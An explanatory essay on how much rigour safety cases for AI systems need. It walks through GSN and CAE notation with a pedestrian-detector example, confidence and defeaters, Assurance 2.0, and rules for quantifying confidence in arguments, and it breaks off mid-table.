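# How much rigour a safety case for an AI system needs

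## What a safety case is and what rigour means in it

A safety case is a document in which developers argue step by step, from evidence, that their system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. More recently they have begun to write them for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A safety case is one type of assurance case, which is the same kind of document for any critical property, such as security or reliability.

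A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Adelard, the firm that developed the CAE notation, gives the example "Unit testing is complete" in its short guide *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. Evidence is what the claims ultimately rest on, such as a test report or a reliability analysis. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an argument as a connected series of claims that together establish an overall claim. Adelard also uses "argument" for a single step in such a series, meaning the stated reason why some lower claims or evidence should persuade a reader of the claim above them.

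*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. At that time, developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly showed that a product was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s called that approach into question because the rules gave developers little reason to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. Barrell (1992), who then headed the offshore division of the British safety regulator, traced the country's approach to hazardous plants on land to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works. At sea, the turning point was the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, which killed 167 people on a North Sea platform. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106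 recommendations, the first of which was that the law should require operators to submit a safety case to the regulator for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

Typically the developer writes the case, someone independent reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator then decides whether to build, buy, license or release the system. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so readers should assume that the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise. A list of good practices does not meet that burden, because the case has to explain why the practices were enough to make the remaining risk acceptable. In the established industries, engineers start the document when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. Haddon-Cave (2017),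 in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called the safety case "an aid to thinking" and wanted it to argue that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe.

### A pedestrian detector in two notations

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system. The developers designed SMIRK to assist a human driver on rural roads and ran it only in a simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the radar shows that the car will hit one in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the system brakes at full power.

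The network can fail dangerously in two ways. It can miss a pedestrian, which may well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It can also mistake an animal or a traffic cone for a pedestrian and trigger the brakes needlessly, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. Borg and colleagues require the network to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to keep false detections within 80 metres to at most 0.1% per image.

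A small safety case built on those two limits looks like this in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s.

| Element | Shape | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, goal | Rectangle | The pedestrian detector is safe enough for use in the braking system. | Top of the diagram |
| C1, context | Rounded box | Rural country roads, a driver at the wheel, and objects less than four seconds from collision | G1 |
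| S1, strategy | Parallelogram | Argument over each hazard | G1 |
| A1, assumption | Oval marked A | The detector can cause harm only by missing a pedestrian or by ghost braking. | S1 |
| J1, justification | Oval marked J | Error rates within the limits in G2 and G3 keep the risk acceptable. | S1 |
| G2, goal | Rectangle | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. | S1 |
| G3, goal | Rectangle | The detector raises at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres. | S1 |
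| A2, assumption | Oval marked A | The test images are representative of the conditions in C1. | G2 and G3 |
| Sn1, solution | Circle | Test results for missed pedestrians | G2 |
| Sn2, solution | Circle | Test results for false alarms | G3 |

In the diagram, lines with solid arrowheads run from each goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads run to contexts, assumptions and justifications. The lines must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly. Goals are written as full sentences because they assert something, while solutions are noun phrases because they only refer to an item of evidence.

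The limit of one false alarm per thousand images applies only to images in which the radar already reports an object on a collision course. If it applied to all driving, it would allow one false alarm every 100 seconds, because the camera delivers ten images a second.

The same case in CAE reads as follows.

- Claim 1: The pedestrian detector is safe enough for use in the braking system, on rural country roads with a driver at the wheel, for objects less than four seconds from collision.
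  - Argument 1: Split the claim by hazard.
    - Sideclaim 1: The detector can cause harm only by missing a pedestrian or by ghost braking, and error rates within the limits in Claims 2 and 3 keep the risk acceptable.
    - Claim 2: The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
      - Argument 2: Infer performance in use from performance on test images.
        - Sideclaim 2: The test images are representative of the conditions in Claim 1.
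        - Evidence 1: Test results for missed pedestrians.
    - Claim 3: The detector raises at most one false alarm per thousand images within 80 metres.
      - Argument 3: Make the same inference, again under Sideclaim 2.
        - Evidence 2: Test results for false alarms.

A sideclaim is a condition that must hold for one step of the argument to be sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) write sideclaims out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* to show reviewers where the argument might fail. In GSN, an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, whereas a sideclaim is a claim that must be defended. Sideclaim 1 would be hard to defend as it stands. A detector could find the pedestrian, satisfy both limits and still place him two metres from where he is, so Borg and colleagues also set a limit of 50 centimetres on position errors.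 SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. Safety engineers call objections like the one to Sideclaim 1 defeaters, and these need their own notation.

### Risk in the claim, confidence in the claim

Under Claim 2, the detector may miss up to seven cases in a hundred. A separate number states how confident an engineer should be that the detector stays within that limit. Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, but past records show that such forecasts are wrong one time in twenty, so a more careful forecaster would add that she is 95% confident. The 95% is a property of the forecasting process. She should give a confidence figure even if the forecast is itself a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

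In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a safety claim sets an upper limit on that risk. For example, in a specimen safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Confidence is the degree of belief that the claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence.

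The stronger a claim is, the less confidence the same evidence supports. An engineer might be 99% confident from a set of test results that a detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, but only 60% confident that it misses at most 4%. Barrett and colleagues describe how developers can choose between a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. A reader who sees the 4% without the 60% will mistake the case with the stronger claim for the better one.

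Some uncertainty comes from chance in the world, which engineers call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a child may step out from behind a parked van, where no camera on the car could have seen her sooner. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the world and can be reduced with more information. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a way to check for epistemic uncertainty in a learned component. Engineers plot accuracy against the amount of training data, and if the curve is still climbing, more data would remove some of the errors.

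The claim in a safety case should account for chance by stating a rate that the system must stay under, and confidence in that claim should reflect the assessor's ignorance. Chance and ignorance need different remedies. If engineers know from many varied tests that the miss rate is 7%, and that is too high, they need a better sensor, a better network or a slower car. If their only evidence is seven misses in 100 images, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 14%, and they need more tests before they can say what is wrong.

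### The three parts of rigour

Rigour means how strict the reasoning is, how deep and broad the evidence is, and how independently people have challenged both. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, similarly calls for careful assessment of evidence and reasoning, and an active search for objections to counter confirmation bias.

In a strict inference, if the lower claims and the sideclaim are true, the upper claim must be true. Suppose an engineer argues that a 7% miss rate hardly matters, because the camera takes ten images a second and the chance of missing the same pedestrian five times running is 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. The arithmetic is correct, but the inference needs a sideclaim that misses in successive images are independent, and that is almost certainly false. Whatever hid the pedestrian in one image, such as a dark coat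 against a dark hedge, is still there a tenth of a second later. If misses always came in long runs, the chance of five together would stay close to 7%. Borg and colleagues avoid assuming independence by requiring that, in 99% of runs of five images, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

Evidence has depth when it tests a claim thoroughly and breadth when it tests the claim in different ways. Barrett and colleagues, using measures from Bloomfield and Rushby, look at how much a piece of evidence E changes belief in a claim C, for example by the difference P(C | E) − P(C). The final probability alone says little about the strength of the evidence, because it can be high when people already believed the claim. For a second piece of evidence, they use the ratio P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁), which is high when the second result is likely if the claim is true but hard to predict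 from the first result alone.

Invented figures for Claim 2 illustrate the effect. After one round of simulator tests, an engineer gives the claim a probability of 0.60. A second round on images from the same simulator would succeed with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.97 if it is false, because any flaw in the simulator affects both rounds. Success in that round would leave her probability at about 0.60. A trial with a real camera on a test track might succeed with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.08 if it is false, and success would raise her probability to about 0.95.

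Independence matters because people who build a system have trouble noticing what they overlooked. Barrett and colleagues want challengers from outside the company who are explicitly tasked with finding flaws. The National Academies want the team that checks a learned component to be separate from the teams that specify and build it, and to collect its own data. If one team chooses both the training images and the test images, and nobody on it thinks of pedestrians under umbrellas, the detector will not be trained on them and the tests will not reveal the gap.

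How much rigour a safety case needs depends on criticality, which is how much harm could follow if its claim were false. Barrett and colleagues say that confidence must increase with criticality, and that less is enough for a system that can do little damage. On a simple calculation, the expected harm is the probability that the claim is false multiplied by the damage that would result, so if the damage grows a hundredfold, the probability must fall to a hundredth to keep the expected harm the same.

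All three parts of rigour have to rise together, because an excess of one does not make up for a lack of another. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that confidence in a conclusion depends on the justification for the inference and on confidence in each premise. Even perfect logic therefore gives only weak support to a conclusion when the evidence is weak. Without outside challenge, nobody has much reason to trust the safety case authors' own estimate of the logic or the evidence. Established industries build this principle into standards, often through integrity levels that set how much work a function requires, but Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in 2025.

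### Why learned components upset the usual checks

Engineers specify what each part of a conventional program must do and check the code against that specification. They trace requirements to code, analyse the program without running it and sometimes use model checking, which automatically explores the program's possible states. These methods require a specification and code that a person can read, and a learned pedestrian detector has neither.

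Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians largely because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to one. The training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can collect data for every possible input. Safety between the examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training images should produce a response between the two correct ones. Engineers can prove a few properties, such as that very small changes to the pixels will not change the output. But these proofs cover only narrow classes of disturbance and the methods do not scale to large networks, so most checking is done by testing.

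Tests can mislead when a system's behaviour depends on accidents of the data. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of bears. It would have done well on any test set in which the bears stood in snow. A reviewer might have found such a rule by reading the code of an ordinary program, but a large network consists of numerical parameters, with no line that refers to snow. Training also tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors become more frequent if the rare cases become common. This happens when medical imaging systems trained on a university hospital's patients are used at a hospital with a different mix of patients.

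SMIRK has a weakness of this sort because its training images come from a simulator. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the images of things that are not pedestrians. They added a "safety cage", which rejects images unlike the training data. This is a sensible precaution, but engineers can test it only on unfamiliar images they have thought of, and they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the system will encounter on the road.

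New kinds of object will keep appearing, so the National Academies want developers to collect data on them and retrain their detectors. Retraining may shift every parameter in a network, whereas a programmer who alters one function can often show that the rest of the program is unchanged. A detector that has learned to recognise people on electric scooters may have become worse at recognising people in wheelchairs. Because the earlier tests were run on the previous version, the developer has to repeat them or argue that the results still apply.

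Narrow operating conditions make a safety case easier to build. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) reports that the British nuclear industry does not see AI as a mature technology that can easily meet its conservative approach to safety. The paper still outlines a safety case for a robot on a nuclear site, partly because the robot's surroundings are usually well constrained. Even in narrow conditions, the effort is considerable. Borg and colleagues assembled 34 artefacts, from data sets to test logs, for one network on simulated country roads, and still told readers never to use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

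Evidence on how far rigour can address these difficulties comes from logic and probability theory, the statistics of testing, developers' published safety cases, field records, evaluations of frontier models, studies of how reviewers judge safety cases, and accident inquiries.

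## How safety-case notations record doubt

Every line in a GSN diagram is an assertion. For the pedestrian detector, the line from G2 to Sn1 means that the test results are enough to establish a miss rate of at most 7%. An engineer would draw the same line for 100 test images as for 100,000, so a reader could not tell from the diagram how many she had. A CAE diagram has the same problem if its author leaves out the sideclaims. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) sorts these unstated assertions into three kinds: that the lower claims are enough to establish the claim above them, that the stated context is the right one, and that an item of evidence is good enough for its claim.

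Assumptions and justifications partly solve the problem. Readers can see from A1 what the split by hazard depends on, but nothing supports A1, so they still do not know whether it is true.

### Claim points and challenges in GSN

SCSC added two further remedies in version 3 of the GSN standard, in May 2021. One is the assurance claim point, a small named black rectangle on the line that carries the assertion. It refers the reader to a separate confidence argument, where the authors give grounds for believing the assertion, list what they do not know, and explain why they can tolerate those gaps. For the line between G2 and Sn1, the confidence argument would cover who ran the tests, how they chose the images and whether they used enough of them. SCSC wants this material kept apart from the main argument because authors who mix the two tend to include anything that might bear on safety, which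 makes the weak points hard to find.

The guidance uses a hypothetical insulin pump as an example. The main argument for the pump's safety cites a design document, and a claim point marks the assertion that the document matches the pumps in use. One gap is that patients might modify their pumps. The guidance answers that patients are trustworthy, that nobody has reported a modification, and that the pump's built-in consistency checks would probably detect tampering. The consistency checks are by far the best answer, because a patient who alters a pump has little reason to report it.

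If a gap is too large to tolerate, the developers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the main argument, or strengthen the existing evidence. SCSC asks for a claim point only on lines that are critical, unusual or hard to defend, so a line without one may mean either that the author found the assertion obvious or that she never thought about it.

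Claim points let authors defend a case, and Version 3 also provides symbols for attacking one with counter-claims and counter-evidence. In SCSC's example, a team argues that it has identified every threat because it ran a structured brainstorm and recorded the results in a register. A challenger objects that structured brainstorming is a poor method, and the team replies that standards recommend it. Then a threat turns up that is missing from the register, and the team replies that it could not arise where the system operates. Both exchanges stay on the diagram, where a later reviewer can judge them. The reply about standards is weak, because a recommendation for the method does not show that this particular brainstorm found every threat.

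In a safety case, a defeater is any specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. It can rebut a claim with evidence that the claim is false, undercut the reasoning that leads to the claim, or undermine the evidence by showing that it is untrustworthy.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

Assurance 2.0 is a method built around sideclaims and defeaters. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) limits a case to five kinds of step, called blocks.

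| Block | What the author does | Example from the detector's case |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a general claim with a precise one | "Safe enough" becomes limits on misses and ghost braking |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | One claim for each hazard |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | Performance on the road, from performance on test images |
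| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The overall miss rate, from the rates by day and by night |
| Evidence incorporation | Draws a factual claim from a document | "The network missed 50 of 1,000 pedestrians", from the test report |

Evidence enters the argument in two stages. The test report supports a claim about something measured, such as 50 misses among 1,000 pedestrians. A substitution then leads to a claim about something useful, such as a miss rate of at most 7% on rural roads. Bloomfield and Rushby use a story from the Second World War to show why the stages need separating. The US Army Air Force had counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of damaged planes, against 1.11 in the engines, and asked statisticians where to add armour. All the planes in the count had come home, so the figures showed where a plane could be hit and survive. The statistician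 Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where there were fewer holes, such as on the engines.

Each step must be a strict inference, which logicians call deductive. With W for the sideclaim, S₁ to Sₙ for the lower claims and C for the upper claim, the step reads:

(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) implies C

Logically, the sideclaim, W, is one more premise. When a claim is split by hazard, W is the premise that all the hazards have been found and considered both singly and in combination.

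An argument is valid if it has a single top claim and every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or an accepted doubt. Software can check this. An argument is sound if its premises are also true. Only people can judge that, because a program cannot tell from the diagram whether, for example, the test images resemble rural roads.

A developer or assessor who doubts part of the case attaches a defeater to it. Until someone has investigated, the affected claim and any claims that rest on it count as unsupported rather than false, because showing that the test images are unrepresentative doesn't prove that the detector misses more than 7% of pedestrians. If the defeater turns out to be mistaken, the authors record why, and the claim counts as supported again. If it is correct, they must change the argument or the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

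A doubt can be accepted only if the risk it poses falls below a threshold. The people writing the safety case judge that risk by considering how likely they are to have misjudged the doubt and how bad the worst consequence would be. Small doubts also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of warnings that a program-analysis tool cannot settle and people must review by hand. Ten such judgements might be tolerable, but a hundred might not be.

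In Assurance 2.0, the work stops when the case is indefeasible, which means the developers are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. The term comes from the theory of knowledge. An indefeasible case can still have known doubts if someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them. According to the manifesto *Assurance 2.0*, a case is not indefeasible if there may be doubts that nobody has discovered, or known ones that nobody has dealt with.

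### How much a piece of evidence weighs

A test result can agree with a claim and still do little to support it. The useful comparison is between how probable the result would be if the claim were true and how probable it would be if the claim were false. I. J. Good, who worked on the idea with Alan Turing while they were breaking codes in the Second World War, measured the weight of evidence E for a claim C as:

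log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose that C is Claim 2 (the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians) and E is a pass in a test on clear daylight images. A detector that satisfies the claim passes with probability 0.9, and one that does not satisfy it passes with probability 0.6, because daylight images are easy. The ratio is 1.5, and its logarithm to base 10 is 0.18. If the engineer instead tests at dusk and in rain, the first probability is still 0.9 but the second falls to 0.05. The ratio is then 18, and its logarithm is 1.26.

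The evidence multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio. An engineer who starts at even odds would be 60% confident after the daylight pass, or about 95% confident after the dusk pass. If she started at 10%, she would end at 14% after the daylight pass or 67% after the dusk pass. About seven daylight passes would match one dusk pass if they were independent of each other, which is unlikely with similar images. A failure in the daylight test would be stronger evidence than a pass. Its probability is 0.1 for a good detector and 0.4 for a bad one, so it would cut the odds to a quarter of their previous value, whereas a pass raises them by only half.

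P(E | not C) is the hardest number to supply. "More than 7%" covers both a detector that misses 8% of pedestrians and one that misses 40%, and the first is far more likely to pass. The engineer therefore has to specify what sort of bad detector she means. *Assurance 2.0* mostly recommends informal ratings such as low, medium and high over numbers, but it is still useful to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In one of its examples, an analyst offers "Passed N tests" as evidence of reliability. Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so the analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row with no other failures. In another example, a checking tool worked well on the previous version of a system, but the system's requirements have since changed. Without further information, that evidence has no weight for the new version.

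### Three defeaters for the pedestrian detector

Suppose, with invented figures, that SMIRK's network misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in the test images, or 5%. A reviewer attaches a defeater to Sideclaim 2 (A2 in the GSN version), objecting that the test set is unrepresentative of rural roads. This undercuts the inference because the count may be correct and still be a poor guide to performance on the road. Borg and colleagues took their images from a simulator, so the developers cannot dismiss the objection, and more images from the same simulator would not answer it. A separate team could answer it by recording pedestrians on a random sample of rural roads, hours and seasons, and testing the network on those recordings. If the miss rate stays near 5%, the developers can mark the defeater as refuted. If it rises to 12%, they have evidence against Claim 2 itself and must improve the network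 or narrow the claim.

This answer introduces a new defeater, which is that some of the labels may be wrong. A simulator can label its own images because it placed the pedestrians, but people have to label images from a real camera. The reviewer attaches the defeater to Evidence 1 (Sn1), which it undermines. People and networks tend to overlook the same pedestrians. If the labellers overlooked 30 people in dark clothing and the network missed them too, the true result is 80 misses among 1,030 pedestrians, or 7.8%, which is over the limit. To answer the defeater, a second group should label a random sample without seeing the existing labels, so that the errors can be estimated and the rate recalculated. Both groups may miss a dark coat against a dark hedge, so recordings from a thermal camera would be a better check than having more people look at the same image.

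The reviewer then notices that no image shows fog. Even a random sample can lack a rare condition, so this defeater also applies to Sideclaim 2. The developers could record pedestrians in fog. They could instead exclude fog from the operating conditions, but the case would then need a new claim that the car recognises fog and that somebody or something switches the system off. Or they could propose to accept the gap as a residual doubt. Even if the network missed every pedestrian in fog, its overall miss rate would stay within 7% as long as fog accounted for no more than about 2% of encounters. An assessor should still hesitate to accept the gap, because fog blinds both the camera and the driver, who is the other safeguard, so these misses would be more dangerous than average.

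### Arguing by elimination, and keeping the record

An author can also build a whole case out of defeaters. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein called their version of this eliminative argumentation and based it on a method that Francis Bacon proposed for science in 1620. The author starts from the claim that the detector is unsafe, lists the ways that could be true, and refutes each one. In Assurance 2.0, this requires an "exact defeater", whose claim is the precise negation of the one it attacks. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that engineers have applied eliminative argumentation to real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. SCSC cites a report on seven automotive, rail and industrial systems which suggests that the approach increases confidence in a case. Refuting a long list of trivial doubts could also increase confidence, so this is weaker support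 than it may appear.

The argument needs a sideclaim that the list of defeaters is complete, just as a split by hazard needs one for its list of hazards. An author who has dealt with fog and faulty labels has shown nothing about a rider leading a horse along the verge if nobody thought of that case. SCSC suggests applying a fixed set of guidewords to every part of the argument. This gives the search a clear stopping point, but the search is only as thorough as the guidewords. The manifesto suggests assigning a different team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. That team's task is easier than defending the claim, because one strong defeater is enough.

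Teams also lose track of defeaters after they have found them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form for documenting defeaters, partly because several in the literature amounted to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria, which they turned into a form with six headings: what, why, who, when, where and how. The form has fields for the claim under attack, the reviewer's expertise, the conditions that trigger the problem, the remedy and the remaining risk.

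One of their example cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and has to detect other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that combining several sensors made detection more reliable. But when the sensors disagreed, the drone could alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it, which the card records as happening in 15 of 100 test missions. The card also shows that a completed form can contain a poor answer. It lists radar clutter and partly hidden objects as causes, but the remedy is to stop the camera from pointing too near the sun, which addresses neither cause.

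Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents minor defeaters and leaves out serious ones to make a case look robust. They demonstrated the cards on two case studies but have not yet studied how other people use them. For learned components, the most useful fields may be the version number and the conditions for revisiting a defeater. If the developers retrain the pedestrian detector on the same images, their check of the labels is still valid, but the road test is not, because it tested a different network.

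### Whether every step must be deductive

Many safety engineers think that Assurance 2.0 asks for too much logic. SCSC observes that assurance cases use inductive steps throughout, in which true premises make a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it, and it uses confidence arguments to justify these steps. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, defend informal argument more broadly. They argue that people mostly reason about what is likely, that they rarely agree on starting points, and that a formal argument can leave out context that matters for safety, such as how hospital staff will use a machine.

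Bloomfield and Rushby reply that if the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the upper one, either the step is a fallacy or a premise is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their own conclusions are still only reasonable or plausible, because their premises are. Much of the dispute is therefore about where to record the doubt. Kaas and Habli describe a developer who tells a colleague that a medical system is safe because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy. A clinician would also need to know why that measure is relevant to safe use. Bloomfield and Rushby would make that explanation a sideclaim.

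Statistical evidence is a harder case. Sideclaim 2 does not make Argument 2 deductive, because even a representative sample may happen to contain pedestrians who are unusually easy to detect. The miss rate in the test could then be below 7% while the true rate is above it. *Assurance 2.0* deals with this, in its own example of statistical testing, by writing the confidence into the claim. The weaker claim that "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, with 95% confidence" can follow deductively from a large enough test and a theory of sampling.

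An author can also meet the requirement without giving any reasoning. The manifesto lets developers who are still working on a case add a sideclaim that amounts to "something missing here" as a reminder of the gap. A careless author could write "the evidence is sufficient" in the same place and get a valid argument. The manifesto also allows inductive steps where strictly necessary. Its rule is still the better default for highly critical systems, because a reviewer can challenge a specific bad sideclaim, whereas under SCSC's guidance an author may leave the link unexplained.

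### Whether indefeasibility is within reach for learned components

Kaas and Habli argue that the claim at the top of a safety case is fallible knowledge. Even if people believe it for good reasons and reached it by a reliable process, it can still be wrong. They consider certainty impossible in practice for AI, because a system's behaviour can depart from what its developers intended, nobody can tell from its parameters why it behaves as it does, and the same system may be used in many different settings. For example, a system that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator might systematically misjudge patients at a hospital in Tokyo if its developers trained it on patients in London.

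This argument does not refute Assurance 2.0, because Kaas and Habli distinguish infallible knowledge, which could not have been false, from indefeasible knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that people cannot know that their premises are true. They ask for a search for doubts that is thorough enough to justify confidence that no credible ones remain.

Bloomfield and Rushby hold that justified confidence needs a near-complete understanding of how a system works, but their 2024 paper mainly addresses conventional systems such as flight controls. In an earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they concede that it may be infeasible to discover reasons to trust a finished system that uses AI or machine learning, because it lacks the structure and design that could supply them. Without such reasons, developers have little basis for ruling out surprises. For example,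 the team whose network identified bears by the snow behind them might have sincerely believed that no credible doubt remained until the network failed to recognise a bear on grass.

On the other hand, Bloomfield and Rushby present the manifesto's extra rigour partly as a response to machine learning, having seen conventional assurance cases struggle with autonomous systems. A demanding standard is useful even when a case fails it, because the unanswered defeaters show the developers what to work on. Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how to demand less of the learned component, by placing it in a design that requires little or no trust in it. SMIRK does this for ghost braking, one of its two hazards. The network cannot trigger the brakes unless the radar reports an object on a collision course, which limits the opportunities for ghost braking. For the other hazard, a missed pedestrian,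 the driver is the only safeguard.

Indefeasibility is therefore a realistic aim for a narrow claim, such as a stated miss rate for one version of a detector in conditions the developers have sampled. It is also realistic for a system in which other parts limit the effects of the network's mistakes. It is much harder to defend for a general-purpose model, because users keep using it in new settings, and each brings doubts the developers have not yet examined.

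## Putting a number on confidence in an argument

An argument can pass the logical test of Assurance 2.0 even though its authors believe some premises far more firmly than others. An assessor who is 99% sure of one claim and 80% sure of another may mark both as true, and a reader of the diagram will not see the difference. Numbers would show the difference, but they can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that decision-makers before the Bay of Pigs invasion understood the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. But before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk, while engineers had serious but unquantified worries about how its seals would behave in the cold.

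The assessor assigns a confidence to each piece of evidence and each sideclaim at the bottom of the argument, then uses a rule to work out her confidence in the claims above.

### The product of confidences and the sum of doubts

The two oldest rules in Assurance 2.0 need only simple arithmetic. With c for the confidence in each premise and d for the doubt (1 − c), they are:

product: confidence = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

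sum of doubts: confidence ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Two premises at 90% confidence give 81% if their confidences are multiplied and 80% if their doubts are added. The product is correct only if the premises are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby show that the sum of doubts holds however the premises are related, though Barrett and colleagues believe that it needs independence too. The sum describes the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together, so their doubts add up in full.

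Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a fragment of a safety case about the misuse of a frontier model for cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for types of attack that do not exist yet, so the case relies on the developer to notice new ones and react. The fragment's main claim is that the developer will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the developer takes the model offline within one more day. Seven probabilities are needed: one for the evidence and one for the sideclaim of each supporting claim, plus one for the sideclaim of the step that joins the three.

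With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, the product rule gave the main claim a confidence of 17%. The sum of doubts gave zero, because the doubts came to 150%. Barrett and colleagues worked backwards and found that 95% confidence in the main claim would take about 99.3% in each of the seven parts under either rule. They thought this would be extremely hard to reach, since one of the seven is a forecast of whether executives would shut down a product that earns money. The fragment is also a small piece of a much larger case. If a case had seventy such parts, each would need about 99.93% for the same result.

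Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both produce values that shrink at every level of the argument and hardly depend on its structure. Adding a supporting claim always lowers the result, so a thorough case scores worse than a sketchy one. This happens because both rules estimate the chance that every premise is true. That chance is only a lower limit on confidence in the conclusion, since a conclusion can be true even when a premise is false.

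### A different rule for each type of step

Bloomfield and Rushby's new method separates logic from probability. The logical test still requires every supporting claim to be true. For the probability, the assessor considers all the ways the upper claim could be false and estimates how many each supporting claim rules out. The rule for combining these estimates depends on how much the supporting claims overlap in what they rule out.

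Suppose an assessor has two kinds of evidence for the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as leftover debugging instructions that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim, and analysing the code without running it gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by her confidence in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse. If that is 90%, the final figure is 89.5%.

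The 89.5% is less than the 95% she had from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak. But if the analysis shares the tests' blind spots, she still has her original reasons for trusting the tests. Her overall confidence should therefore be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by her confidence in the sideclaim gives the upper claim no chance of being true if the sideclaim is false, so the 89.5% is best read as another lower limit.

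**Partitioned claims.** Here each supporting claim deals with a separate part of the problem. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The rule is a weighted average:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

A 99% sideclaim that the list is complete and free of overlaps reduces this to 89.6%.

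The average is correct when only one part applies at a time. For example, a journey might take place by day, at dusk or at night, and the average would be the chance that the detector works on that journey. The average is wrong if the upper claim is that all the hazards are under control, because that claim cannot be more probable than the weakest claim it depends on, which here has a probability of 80%.

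**Contained claims.** Sometimes a second item of evidence rules out nothing new, as when a team tests a detector again on images from the same simulator. The combined confidence is then the higher of the two figures. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this rule useful only as a cautious minimum when an author cannot defend the assumption that the items are independent.

The claims in the cyberattack fragment are **cumulative**, because staff can revise the safety case only after someone has detected the attack, and the shutdown depends on both. The assessor multiplies the probability of each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. With 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for shutdown, the result is 21.8%, the same as under the old product rule. The new method also multiplies by the sideclaims, so the requirement of 99.3% in every part still applies. That requirement may be slightly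 too strict, because a team that took two days to detect an attack and three to revise the case would still finish within the week.

Bloomfield and Rushby also apply all the rules to one set of numbers, three claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Rule | Relation between the claims | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
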